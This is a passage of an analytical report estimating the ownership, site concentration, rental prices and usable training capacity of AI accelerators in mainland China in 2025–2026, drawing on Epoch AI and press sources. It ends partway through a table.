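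Some of those chips surely belong to the state, because the four groups leave out state-owned banks, energy companies and the armed forces, for which there are no useful counts. But the remainder must also include chips held by smaller internet companies, private cloud providers, carmakers and Huawei itself, along with many of the smuggled Nvidia chips. It is therefore possible but unlikely that the state owns most of the stock.

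The belief may come partly from the official EFLOPS figures. These cover computing power in the whole country, including private data centres, but are easy to mistake for the government's own capacity.

Who owns the chips is also a poor guide to who uses them. China Mobile earned 5.3 billion yuan from intelligent computing services in the first half of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. That is about 12 yuan ($1.75) an hour for each H100e of its reported capacity, averaged over the half-year. The Financial Times reported A100 rental prices that work out at about $2.30 an hour per H100e, so China Mobile is probably renting much of its capacity to customers, some of them private companies.

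## How concentrated the stock is, by owner and by site

ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba together probably own about 30% of the accelerators in mainland China, but the true share could be anywhere from 10% to just over 50%. Worldwide, five American companies own about 71%. China's figure is lower partly because more than half of its stock has no identified owner. Chinese sites are small by world standards. The largest with a published estimate has about a twelfth of the computing power of the largest American site.

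### Two measures

The simplest measure of concentration is the combined share of the three or five largest owners, but it doesn't reflect how the chips are divided among them. The Herfindahl index reflects this division because it is the sum of the squares of every owner's percentage share, so one dominant owner raises it sharply. The index ranges from almost zero, when there are countless tiny owners, to 10,000, when one owner has everything.

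| Shares of five owners (%) | Top three | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 30, 30, 5, 5 | 90% | 900 + 900 + 900 + 25 + 25 = 2,750 |
| 70, 10, 10, 5, 5 | 90% | 4,900 + 100 + 100 + 25 + 25 = 5,150 |

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of owners with equal shares that would produce the same index. An index of 2,750 is equivalent to 3.6 such owners, and an index of 5,150 to 1.9.

### The mainland stock by owner

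The table shows both measures for the company and carrier ranges from the previous two sections. The denominator is 2.9 million H100e, the middle projection for deliveries through September 2026. A few holdings are estimates for May or June, which makes little difference.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, each | 100,000 | 300,000 | 500,000 |
| Baidu | 20,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 |
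| DeepSeek | 20,000 | 26,500 | 33,000 |
| China Mobile | 30,000 | 72,000 | 114,000 |
| China Telecom | 36,000 | 54,000 | 72,000 |
| China Unicom | 23,000 | 34,500 | 46,000 |
| No identified owner | 2.5 million | 1.8 million | 1.0 million |
| Share of the top three | 10% | 31% | 52% |
| Share of the top five | 13% | 36% | 59% |
| Herfindahl index | 40 | 340 | 930 |

The high case is close to impossible, because it gives the three internet companies every chip that reached the mainland in the first nine months of 2026. The low case is hard to believe, because other buyers would have to hold 2.5 million H100e without attracting much notice.

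The calculation also treats each owner outside the table as too small to affect the index. The index is therefore a minimum for any given set of holdings in the table, because a large unlisted owner would raise it.

Such an owner would most likely be missed because its chips were smuggled. The middle figures for the three internet companies leave out the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025. Rented chips also matter if the aim is to measure who uses the computing power. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time from the middle case.

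| Assumption | Largest holder | Top three | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle case | 10% | 31% | 340 |
| The three companies own half of the 660,000 | 14% | 42% | 620 |
| The three companies own all of the 660,000 | 18% | 54% | 980 |
| One unknown buyer owns all of the 660,000 | 23% | 43% | 860 |
| Alibaba's customers use 100,000 of its chips | 10% | 28% | 280 |
| Offshore compute included, counted by user | 25% | 40% | 740 |

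Renting spreads out the use of chips when a cloud company serves many small customers, but ByteDance's rentals abroad concentrate it. The last row adds 1.2 million H100e of offshore compute and assigns about 710,000 of that to ByteDance, counting the Johor cluster at its forecast size. If that forecast is right, ByteDance uses about a quarter of all the computing power available to Chinese companies but owns only about a tenth of the chips on the mainland.

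The definition of an owner matters less. Counting all the public holders as one owner with 300,000 H100e would raise the index from 340 to about 430.

### Comparison with the world

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about 25%. If the other four split their combined share of about 46% equally, the Herfindahl index for the world would be about 1,150, and a less equal split would make it higher. That is equivalent to at most nine equal owners, compared with about 29 in the middle case for China.

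The comparison probably exaggerates how widely Chinese ownership is spread. Epoch AI can assign most of the world's chips to a few well-documented companies, but most Chinese chips have no known owner. Even so, the top five's share in China would reach 71% only if holdings were well above the high case or the leading companies owned most of the smuggled chips.

All Chinese buyers together had far less computing power than Google, the largest American owner. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025 and China had roughly 1.1 million, excluding smuggled chips. Even the full mainland stock, about 2 million H100e, was only about 40% of Google's total.

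Epoch AI also says that China had less than any of the top American owners. Counting smuggled chips makes this less certain, because the four companies ranked after Google averaged about 2.3 million H100e, so the smallest must have had less.

Ownership figures can also understate how much compute very large users use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI uses about 1.7 million H100e, close to mainland China's whole stock at the end of 2025, but OpenAI rents nearly all of it and so hardly appears in those figures.

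### From a satellite image to a number of chips

Concentration by site can be very different from concentration by owner, because one company may spread its chips over many cities and several companies may share a campus. Few Chinese companies publish how many chips they have at each site, so the best evidence comes from satellite images.

AI data centres produce so much heat that most need large cooling units on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to get from those units to a number of chips:

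IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

chips = IT power ÷ (rated power per chip × overhead for the rest of the equipment)

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Analysts estimate each cooling unit's capacity from its type, size and number of fans.

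Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) applies this to an Alibaba site north-west of Beijing and finds 169 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI thinks the site uses H20s. Globaia's (2026) copy of Epoch AI's data lists 213,211 of them, or 793 watts per chip, about twice the H20's rated power. At 0.15 H100e each, they total about 32,000 H100e.

The power estimate is the more reliable part of this calculation. Epoch AI believes its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. The check behind that range isn't fully independent, because Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit some of the same reference data. Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause much larger errors, and once led Epoch AI to an unrealistic estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin.

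Assuming the wrong chip can cause a larger error. Huawei's CloudMatrix system draws about 1,460 watts per 910C, so 169 megawatts could run about 116,000 of those chips, or 92,000 H100e, nearly three times the estimate for Zhangbei. The assumption that the site uses H20s is also weaker for half of it, because Alibaba finished installing the new cooling on Buildings 4 to 6 in late 2025, months after Nvidia's last H20 deliveries to China.

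Images also help show whether a building is running. Satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured traces. At Zhangbei in December 2025, snow in some of the fan openings suggested those fans were off. However, the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes this step harder for others to check.

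### Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, is the best-documented large site that uses Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it had 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of IT power in August 2026, using Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs. It grew one building at a time:

| Date | Change | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 running | 19,000 |
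| May 2026 | Building 4 running | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Building 5 running | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (projected) | Building 2 running | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (projected) | Building 6 running | 141,000 |

The December projection relies on a local government announcement that Building 2 had passed a completion check around 23 September. Epoch AI adds three months for installing the servers.

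Because a finished building may still have empty racks, Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding district. Building 6, for example, can reportedly hold 100,000 Ascend 950s. At 76% occupancy and about 0.5 H100e per chip, that comes to 38,000 H100e, close to the 37,000 that Epoch AI adds for it. Huawei's occupancy may differ a lot from the district average. The August total would be about 107,000 H100e if its racks were full and about 53,000 if they were half full.

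Epoch AI reported in November that Horinger had 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's latest figure for Colossus 2 is 1.475 million H100e. Horinger's August total is 5.5% of that, and its projected December total is 7%. The November comparison may have used the December projection, or Colossus 2 may have been smaller at the time.

The time gap is about two years. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest site had 80,000 H100e in August 2024 and 100,000 that September.

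Horinger also shows that the unidentified part of the stock contains some large owners. Huawei isn't in the ownership table, but this one campus would make it the fourth-largest owner in the middle case. Adding Huawei would change the index only slightly, because the campus's 81,000 H100e is less than 3% of the mainland stock.

### Ulanqab and the share held by the largest sites

A site at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, is probably larger. It belongs to VNET, a Chinese data-centre company. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that the site has had 123,000 H100e and 221 megawatts of IT power since December 2025, and projects that it will have 388,000 H100e by late 2027.

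Epoch AI assumes that the chips at Ulanqab are 910Cs, and its description of the estimate mentions no allowance for empty racks. If 76% of the racks were full, as Epoch AI assumes at Horinger, the total would be about 93,000 H100e. Epoch AI lists ByteDance as the owner and user of the chips but marks this as speculative. If Epoch AI is right about the owner and its Ulanqab estimate is correct, ByteDance must own more than the 100,000 H100e in the low case.

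If Horinger reaches its December projection, these two sites and Zhangbei will together have about 259,000 H100e, or 8% of the mainland stock projected for the end of 2026. The three largest American sites have 3.3 million H100e, or about 9% of the American stock if the world total has reached 50 million H100e and the United States still has 72% of it. By this measure, China's chips are not clearly more scattered than America's. China's largest sites are small mainly because its stock is small, although their absolute size still matters for training a single model.

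The Chinese share could easily be higher, because Epoch AI's list may well have missed a large Chinese site. The list covers about 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%, and most of its sites are in the United States.

The stock may become concentrated in Inner Mongolia faster than it becomes concentrated among a few owners. Horinger and Ulanqab, both in Inner Mongolia, together had about 7% of the mainland stock in August 2026. That month the region signed 12 more computing projects worth 186 billion yuan, involving ByteDance's cloud business, Cambricon and China Telecom, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*.

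The size of a campus and its number of racks are both poor guides to its AI capacity. There seems to be no public count of the accelerators at Huawei's largest data centre, a campus in Guizhou described in Taipei Times (2026). China Daily reports 20,000 petaflops from 672 racks at another centre in Horinger, and only 6,000 petaflops from 6,400 racks planned by the power company Datang in Ulanqab. If those figures are for 16-bit computation, they equal about 20,000 and 6,000 H100e.

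### Designed capacity and working chips

Several other sites may be as large as Horinger, but the evidence describes plans or buildings more often than working chips.

| Site | Announced or designed size | Known working capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Wuhu (Huawei and the three carriers) | Reported $37 billion project | Some CloudMatrix systems, number unknown |
| Z.ai, location undisclosed | About 1 gigawatt | Part of the site, amount unknown |
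| DeepSeek, Ulanqab | About 1 gigawatt | None yet |
| Yiwu County, Xinjiang | About 80,500 Nvidia H100s and H200s | Unconfirmed |

A 760-acre "data island" is planned in Wuhu, in eastern China, according to TechRadar's *China's Project Stargate rival is pushing new data centers across the country*. Tom's Hardware's *China is converting farmland into data centers* gives a budget of $37 billion, shared by four companies. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, that would pay for about one gigawatt.

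There is better evidence that Huawei already has some chips in Wuhu. A South China Morning Post report copied on the forum SemiWiki says the company had deployed CloudMatrix 384 there. Even if all of the roughly 300 systems Huawei had installed by September 2025 were in Wuhu, they would total only about 91,000 H100e, and other customers must have had some of them.

In July 2026, Bloomberg reported that Z.ai had finished building a 1-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips. TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026) repeats the report and adds that only part of the site was operating. Bloomberg's source was one person familiar with the matter, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre*.

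The site was very unlikely to be anywhere near full. If one gigawatt is the power for the whole facility, Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling and other losses leaves about 714 megawatts for computing. That could run about 490,000 910Cs, or 387,000 H100e, roughly half of Huawei's likely output for 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* also argues that China can put up a building of this size much faster than it can make the chips to fill it. The site's capacity therefore shows that Z.ai has room to grow, but it isn't a useful guide to how many chips the company has now.

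DeepSeek's site could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. DeepSeek reportedly wants to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs there, which would have about as much computing power as Horinger had in August 2026 and would fill only part of the site. TechNode reports that DeepSeek plans to use them for inference rather than training.

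The Xinjiang plan involves chips that China could get only through smuggling at the time. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports Bloomberg's finding that about 70% of the chips were meant for a single compound in Yiwu County. If developers carried out the plan, that compound would hold about 12% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025. Local authorities approved construction, but this doesn't show that the developers ever obtained the chips.

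## Rental prices as evidence of scarcity or spare capacity

Rents suggest that China had spare accelerators in 2025 and too few in 2026. At the height of the earlier boom, a server with eight H100s rented for about 180,000 yuan a month. Around October 2025 the rent was 40,000 to 60,000 yuan, and by September 2026 it had risen to about 82,500. In 2026, mainly Nvidia's better chips were scarce, and owners of older Huawei servers still struggled to rent them out.

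### What a rent can show

Owners of accelerators raise rental prices when demand exceeds supply and cut them when servers stand idle, because a low rent is better than none. Rental prices are therefore useful evidence of slack, meaning working capacity that nobody is using.

Rental prices are poor evidence of the size of the stock, because they also depend on demand. In the middle projection, the mainland stock grew from about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025 to 2.9 million by September 2026. That alone should have lowered rents, but they rose because demand grew faster. According to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026), Xie Rendong of Tencent's financial cloud business claims that demand is growing three times as fast as supply, although his company benefits if customers believe this.

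Rental prices also cover only a small part of the stock. Xie estimates that rentals make up about 5% of China's computing supply, which would be around 145,000 H100e. ByteDance could have thousands of idle chips in its own data centres without affecting the market rent if it didn't offer them to other companies.

### Rents since the boom

Chinese owners usually quote a monthly rent for a whole server. A server with eight chips provides 5,760 chip-hours in a 720-hour month, so a rent of 82,500 yuan a month is 14.32 yuan per chip-hour, or $2.12 at 6.75 yuan to the dollar.

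| Date | Chip | China: server rent (yuan a month) | China: $ per chip-hour | US: $ per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, probably late 2023 or early 2024 | H100 | about 180,000 | 4.36 | |
| September 2024 | A100 | about 31,000 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| March 2025 | H100 | 75,000 | 1.80 | |
| Around October 2025 | H100 | 40,000–60,000 | 1.00–1.50 | 1.70 |
| March–April 2026 | H100 | 80,000–90,000 | 2.10–2.30 | 2.35 |
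| September 2026 | H100 | 82,500 | 2.12 | 2–3 (August) |
| September 2026 | A100 | 31,500–37,500 | 0.81–0.96 | |

The peak and the March 2025 rent were reported by MIT Technology Review and come here from TechSpot. The comparison of A100 rents is from the Financial Times, as cited by GZERO Media. The next two Chinese figures come from TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026), and those for September 2026 from Shanghai Metals Market's *Indexes Edge Up for Two Cards; H200 Rental at 98,000*. The last American H100 rent is a rough range from Digital Citizen (2026), and the others are one-year contract prices from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026).

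The early figures are less reliable because they come from press interviews and may cover different services. Shanghai Metals Market, a price-reporting company, began publishing a daily index only in July 2026. The index uses transactions and public listings, according to the company's *Launch of SMM GPU Cloud Compute Spot Price Index* (2026).

Rents probably rose less in early 2026 than the table suggests. TrendForce reports an increase of 20–30% since October 2025, but the quoted rents rose by about 55%. The later quotes include rack costs, which may explain much of the difference. An increase of 20–30% would put the rent without rack costs at 60,000 to 78,000 yuan.

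H100 rental prices in the United States rose by almost 40% over the same months, so much of the Chinese increase could reflect worldwide demand for AI rather than export controls. In the spring of 2026, renting an H100 cost about the same in dollars in both countries.

The market also has a composite index, which stood at 16.535 yuan per chip-hour on 20 November, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026). That is 15% above September's H100 rent, but it doesn't show that H100 rents rose by 15%, because the index combines several chips after converting them to H100 units. Shanghai Metals Market's *Launch of the "SMM Computing Power Rental Composite Price Index* (2026) states that the index is not the transaction price of any one model.

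### What tenants pay for each chip

The next table compares rents in late September and early October 2026 with the chips' rated 8-bit speed. The H800 rent comes from Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000*, and the H20 rent comes from its *H20 Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei Lower Bound Loosens, Inference Resources Expand via Direct Contracts*. The conversion assumes eight chips in each Huawei server.

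| Chip | Server rent (yuan a month) | $ per chip-hour | Rent relative to H100 | Speed relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 (five-year contract) | 120,000–125,000 | 3.1–3.2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| H100 | 82,500 | 2.12 | 1 | 1 |
| H800 | 69,000 | 1.77 | 0.84 | 1 |
| Ascend 910C | 65,000 | 1.67 | 0.79 | 0.76–0.81 |
| H20 | 42,500 | 1.09 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| A100 | 37,500 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Ascend 910B | 20,000 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.28–0.40 |

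Renting an H20 costs half as much as renting an H100, although the H20 has only 15% of the arithmetic speed. Its relatively high rent is consistent with its high memory bandwidth and suggests that demand for inference largely sets these prices. The 1.5 million H20s would equal about 770,000 H100s if weighted by rent, compared with 224,000 if weighted by arithmetic speed.

The 910C's rent matches its rated speed surprisingly well, given the problems with Huawei's software. But this rent is an asking price for a single cluster, and it may fall once owners have more of these chips to rent out.

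### Telling a glut price from a scarcity price

Whether a rent is high or low depends on what the server costs its owner:

full monthly cost = server price ÷ months of use + interest + running costs

If the rent is below the running costs, the owner loses money by keeping the server on. If the rent is between the running costs and the full cost, it is a glut price: the owner keeps renting the server out but has no reason to buy another. A rent well above the full cost is a scarcity price, because it would normally attract new servers until the rent fell.

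The calculations below assume five years of continuous rental, no resale value, 5% annual interest on half the purchase price, and running costs of 10,000 yuan a month. For eight H200s, about 5,400 yuan of the running costs is electricity at 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, and the rest is an allowance for space and upkeep.

| Server | Purchase price (yuan) | Full monthly cost (yuan) | Monthly rent (yuan) | Rent ÷ full cost |
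|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 bought at the earlier peak, rented out around October 2025 | 2.2 million | 52,000 | 40,000–60,000 | 0.8–1.2 |
| H200 bought in February 2025, rented out in September 2026 | 2.45 million | 56,000 | 120,000–125,000 | 2.1–2.2 |
| H200 bought and rented out in September 2026 | 6 million | 122,500 | 120,000–125,000 | 1.0 |
| Ascend 910B bought and rented out in September 2026 | 650,000 | 22,000 | 15,000–20,000 | 0.7–0.9 |

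The H100 price is an estimate based on the peak black-market price of 200,000 yuan per chip. The lowest rents of 2025 reflected a mild glut. An owner whose server was idle 40% of the time would have needed about 86,000 yuan a month to break even, which was more than the market rent even in March.

The two H200 rows show why the purchase price matters. Someone who bought early now gets more than twice the full cost, while someone who buys today only breaks even. Today's purchase price of 6 million yuan already includes the scarcity, so breaking even doesn't show that the market is balanced. TrendForce also describes an H200 system that was bought for 2.45 million yuan and was worth 3 million after more than a year of use, which is another sign of scarcity.

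In the same month, the 910B was renting at a price low enough to indicate oversupply, so China had a surplus of that accelerator while it was short of another kind.

The results depend heavily on how long the servers last, and also on which costs are included. With a three-year life, the early H200 buyer would still make a profit, but today's buyer would need about 189,000 yuan a month in rent to break even. UOB Private Bank's gross break-even time for GPUs excludes power, financing, networking and idle time, which makes owning them look more profitable than it is.

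### Other reasons for high or low rents

The rising price of server memory explains little of the rise in H200 server prices. At September's prices, two terabytes of ordinary memory cost about 500,000 yuan. Even if that memory had been free in February 2025, its price rise would account for at most 15% of the 3.55 million yuan increase.

Rental prices depend on contract length. In September, H200 servers cost 135,000 to 143,000 yuan a month on three-year contracts, 10–17% more than on five-year ones. Anyone comparing a short Chinese rental with a long American one could mistake the effect of contract length for a difference in scarcity.

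Low rents can also reflect poor service or legal risk. The cheap A100s of 2024 came from small cloud providers, and Nvidia does not support smuggled chips. Shanghai Metals Market reports that by October 2026, one leading Chinese cloud company required customs declarations and proof of ownership before it would rent servers. Owners without these papers have fewer potential customers and may have to accept lower rents.

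Small or badly placed clusters are cheaper for the same reason. In September, a 910B4 server that the tenant could move to another data centre rented for 20,000 yuan a month, a third more than one that had to stay put. Fast links between servers also make a cluster more valuable for training, so a single server's rent is a poor guide to the cost of a large training cluster.

Computing vouchers can hide a surplus, because a customer with a voucher from a local centre pays less than the listed rent, and the listed rent may not fall even when servers are idle. TechSpot reports that a new centre in Zhengzhou gave vouchers to local technology companies and still struggled to find users.

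Listed rents can also understate a shortage. In September, a customer offered 100,000 yuan a month for a three-month H100 rental, 18% above the top of the usual range, and found nothing available.

### The gap between China and the rest of the world

Nvidia's B300, a late Blackwell chip, gives the clearest evidence that export controls affect the price. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026) cites a report that an eight-chip server cost about 22 million yuan in China in late November, up from 4 million a year earlier. Similar servers in the United States cost $770,000 to $1.2 million, so the Chinese price was about three to four times as high. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) puts the markup at five to six times.

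B300 rents also moved in opposite directions inside and outside China. After the US tightened its rules on remote access in November, one Chinese reseller reported that rents had risen nearly 10%. Outside China, the rent fell from $7.72 per chip-hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). A change in worldwide demand would have pushed both in the same direction. But rents outside China had already begun to fall in October, so the new rule can't explain the whole decline.

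One disputed contract suggests an even larger gap. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) cites financing documents that show Moonshot agreeing in August to rent 32 B300 servers for 432 million yuan. If the contract lasts a year, the rent is about $29 per chip-hour. Bloomberg put the rent at roughly 350% above the American rate. Moonshot says the documents are inaccurate and denies any relationship with the servers' owner.

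### Idle centres beside a shortage

Reports of empty data centres seem to contradict the evidence of scarcity. AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) repeats a claim from Chinese media that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were unused. Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* reports that the national planning commission had set a goal of getting at least 60% of the country's data centres online by the end of the year.

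Timing partly explains the discrepancy. The 80% claim dates from March 2025, when H100 rents had fallen by more than half from their peak. In July 2026, after demand had recovered, Moonshot paused new subscriptions because it was short of servers.

But some capacity was still idle in 2026. Zheng Zheng, deputy general manager of a Shanghai network company, told an industry conference in November that surplus and shortage exist at the same time, Yicai Global reports. Training needs large clusters, while smaller ones can serve users. Demand also varies by time of day, and places with cheap electricity often have few customers.

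Servers with the older Ascend 910B2 can go unrented even at a low price because of where they are. Shanghai Metals Market's *Huawei 910B2 Exit Dilemma* (July 2026) reported rents of only 13,500 to 15,000 yuan a month. Interested companies wanted to combine them with servers they already had in their own data centres, but the owner's servers were elsewhere and difficult to move, so the deals stalled. A batch of the newer 910C had found customers.

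A lab that needs thousands of fast, closely linked chips can't solve its shortage with servers like these. Moonshot's pause is especially good evidence of a shortage because it meant turning away paying customers. Price increases are weaker evidence, since they may only pass on higher costs. TrendForce's *AI Compute Prices Rise Across China* (2026) reports that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent raised their prices for AI computing in the spring of 2026, and that Zhipu (Z.ai) raised its prices again.

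The shortage is also uneven. Gasgoo's *Not Hype, the Compute Shortage Is Real* reports that the brokerage Dongwu Securities found only the top cloud providers could get relatively sufficient high-end computing power. Smaller providers and model developers had much less than they wanted.

The idle centres are also probably too small to matter much nationally. Local intelligent computing centres, owned by cities, state-owned enterprises and technology companies, have at most about 300,000 H100e on the earlier estimate. If 80% of that were idle, it would be 240,000 H100e, or about 9% of the mainland stock in mid-2026. The 80% figure covered only new facilities in 2025, so the idle share across all the centres is probably lower.

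## How much of the stock one training run could use

At the end of 2026, a single Chinese company could probably put about 40,000 H100e of mainland chips into one training run, a little over 1% of the mainland stock. The state could perhaps gather 135,000 H100e by taking over chips from many owners. Training Grok 4, an American model from 2025, in 90 days would have taken about 186,000 H100e. That is the largest training run for which Epoch AI gives an estimate.

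The Chinese figures come from multiplying several fractions, and some of those are little better than guesses. Either result could easily be wrong by a factor of five.

### From chips to training compute

In H100e, the training compute of a run is:

operations = H100e × 16-bit speed of an H100 × utilisation × seconds

For 100,000 H100e running for 90 days at 35% utilisation, this gives:

100,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.35 × 7.8 million = about 2.7 × 10^26

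The 35% is optimistic because it is the top of the 15–35% range that Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes for the main training of Chinese models. At 25%, the same chips would do 1.9 × 10^26 operations. But a developer that trains with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek does, can do more operations on each chip.

Huawei's chips would do about half as much. Cunningham assumes 30% utilisation for a large run on Ascends, and that the cluster makes progress only 40–75% of the time because of failures, restarts and communication delays. The run would therefore average 12–23% of the chips' rated speed, so Ascends totalling 100,000 H100e would do 0.9 to 1.7 × 10^26 operations in 90 days.

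The table converts published estimates for several models into the number of H100e needed to repeat each run in 90 days at 35% utilisation.

| Model | Estimated operations | H100e needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat 2.0 (Meituan) | 1.0 × 10^25 | 3,700 |
| Doubao-pro (ByteDance) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 9,300 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26 | 56,000 |
| Grok 4 (xAI, now SpaceXAI) | 5 × 10^26 | 186,000 |

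Cunningham made the LongCat estimate, and Epoch AI made the others. Epoch AI calls its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative. American companies rarely publish their training compute, and Grok 4 is no longer a good guide to their largest runs. One informal estimate puts the largest run of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, which would take 483,000 H100e.

### Chips that can work on the same model

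The calculation for China starts from the middle projection of 3.2 million H100e on the mainland at the end of 2026. The split below uses the earlier estimates for each channel and puts Huawei's 2026 output at 790,000 H100e, the middle of its range.

| Chips | H100e | Suited to a large training run? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H800, H200 and smuggled chips | 1.07 million | Yes |
| Huawei 910B, 910C and 950DT | 1.11 million | Yes, at about half the efficiency |
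| Nvidia H20, A100 and A800, and AMD chips | 0.31 million | Mostly not |
| Huawei 950PR | 0.38 million | Mostly not |
| Chips from other Chinese designers | 0.36 million | Mostly not |

About two-thirds of the stock is suited to training, but one run can't use all of it. Cunningham points out that chips from different makers have different software, communication systems and number formats, so they can't simply join one tightly synchronised cluster. Some Chinese platforms can send separate jobs to different kinds of chip, but there is little public evidence that anyone has trained a single model across several makers' chips.

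A developer therefore has to choose between Nvidia and Huawei, and either choice makes about a third of the stock available. The low case assumes 25%, roughly the share of the 910C alone. The high case assumes 40%, which would be Nvidia's share if smugglers had brought in about 1.3 million H100e instead of 900,000.

If only half the smuggled chips were usable in large clusters without Nvidia's support, the Nvidia share would fall below a fifth, and Huawei's chips would be the larger pool.

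### Chips that are running and free

Some of these chips have been delivered but aren't running yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) considers delays of one or two quarters between sale and operation. With those delays, only 60–80% of all chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would have been running at that point.

The installed share is higher in China because its stock is growing more slowly. An installation delay of one quarter leaves about 91% of the mainland stock installed, and a delay of two quarters leaves 81%. If another 5% of the chips have failed, the working share falls to 86% or 77%. The calculation uses working shares of 75%, 85% and 95%.

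The share that companies need for serving users is much harder to estimate. Nick Corvino estimated for ChinaTalk that 431,000 H100e are installed for inference and 128,000 for training, which puts training at 23% of the total. Applying that 23% to the chips suited to training would subtract many chips twice, because the calculation already excludes the H20s and 950PRs, which do much of the serving.

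In principle, the chips that are poorly suited to training could do nearly all the inference. They total about 1.05 million H100e, of which roughly 0.9 million would be running. Corvino's inference estimate would be about 860,000 H100e if demand doubled in 2026. This is the only one of his growth scenarios that fits the supply.

Companies also use their better chips, including many 910Cs, to serve users. Moonshot's pause on new subscriptions suggests that it had no spare servers. The middle case assumes that half of the suitable chips are free for training. The low case assumes 25%, which is close to Corvino's ratio, and the high case assumes 75%.

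| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland stock, end of 2026 (H100e) | 2.2 million | 3.2 million | 4.6 million |
| Suited to training and from one maker | 25% | 33% | 40% |
| Installed and working | 75% | 85% | 95% |
| Not needed to serve users | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Chips left (H100e) | 100,000 | 450,000 | 1.3 million |

In the middle case, all of these chips together would do about 1.2 × 10^27 operations in 90 days if they were Nvidia chips, more than twice the estimate for training Grok 4. But they belong to many owners and are spread across many buildings.

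### One company, a consortium or the state

How many of these chips one run can use depends on who organises it. A company can use its own chips without asking anyone. Several companies could agree to lend chips to a joint run, or the government could order owners to hand them over.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, which gives some idea of how large a share one developer can have, but that figure covers all of OpenAI's research, training and inference. In the middle estimate, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba each own about 10% of the mainland stock. They probably own a larger share of the best chips, since many small centres have older ones. The calculation assumes that the largest owner has 10%, 15% or 20% of the free chips.

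In the middle case for the consortium, three companies of this size each lend half of their free chips. Together they contribute about 22% of the national pool, only one and a half times what one of them could use alone. The share is 10% in the low case and 45% in the high case.

The government could reach more owners, but not necessarily all of them. More than half of the stock has no publicly identified owner. Officials surely know more than outside researchers about who owns these chips, but people with smuggled chips have reason to hide them. The calculation uses three cases, in which the state could obtain 40%, 60% or 80% of the free chips.

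The last fraction is the share of these chips at one site, or at sites linked well enough to train together. If the chips at Ulanqab are ByteDance's, Epoch AI's estimate for that site equals about 40% of the middle estimate of ByteDance's holding. The share should be higher among chips of one make, because a company usually installs the same model throughout a building, and lower for a pool drawn from several owners.

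| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company: share of free chips it owns | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| One company: share at one site or well linked | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Consortium: share of free chips it can use | 10% | 22% | 45% |
| Consortium: share at one site or well linked | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| State: share of free chips it can obtain | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| State: share at one site or well linked | 30% | 50% | 70% |

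Multiplying these by the number of free chips gives the size of the run. The operation counts assume 90 days on Nvidia chips at 35% utilisation, and Huawei's chips would do about half as many operations.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
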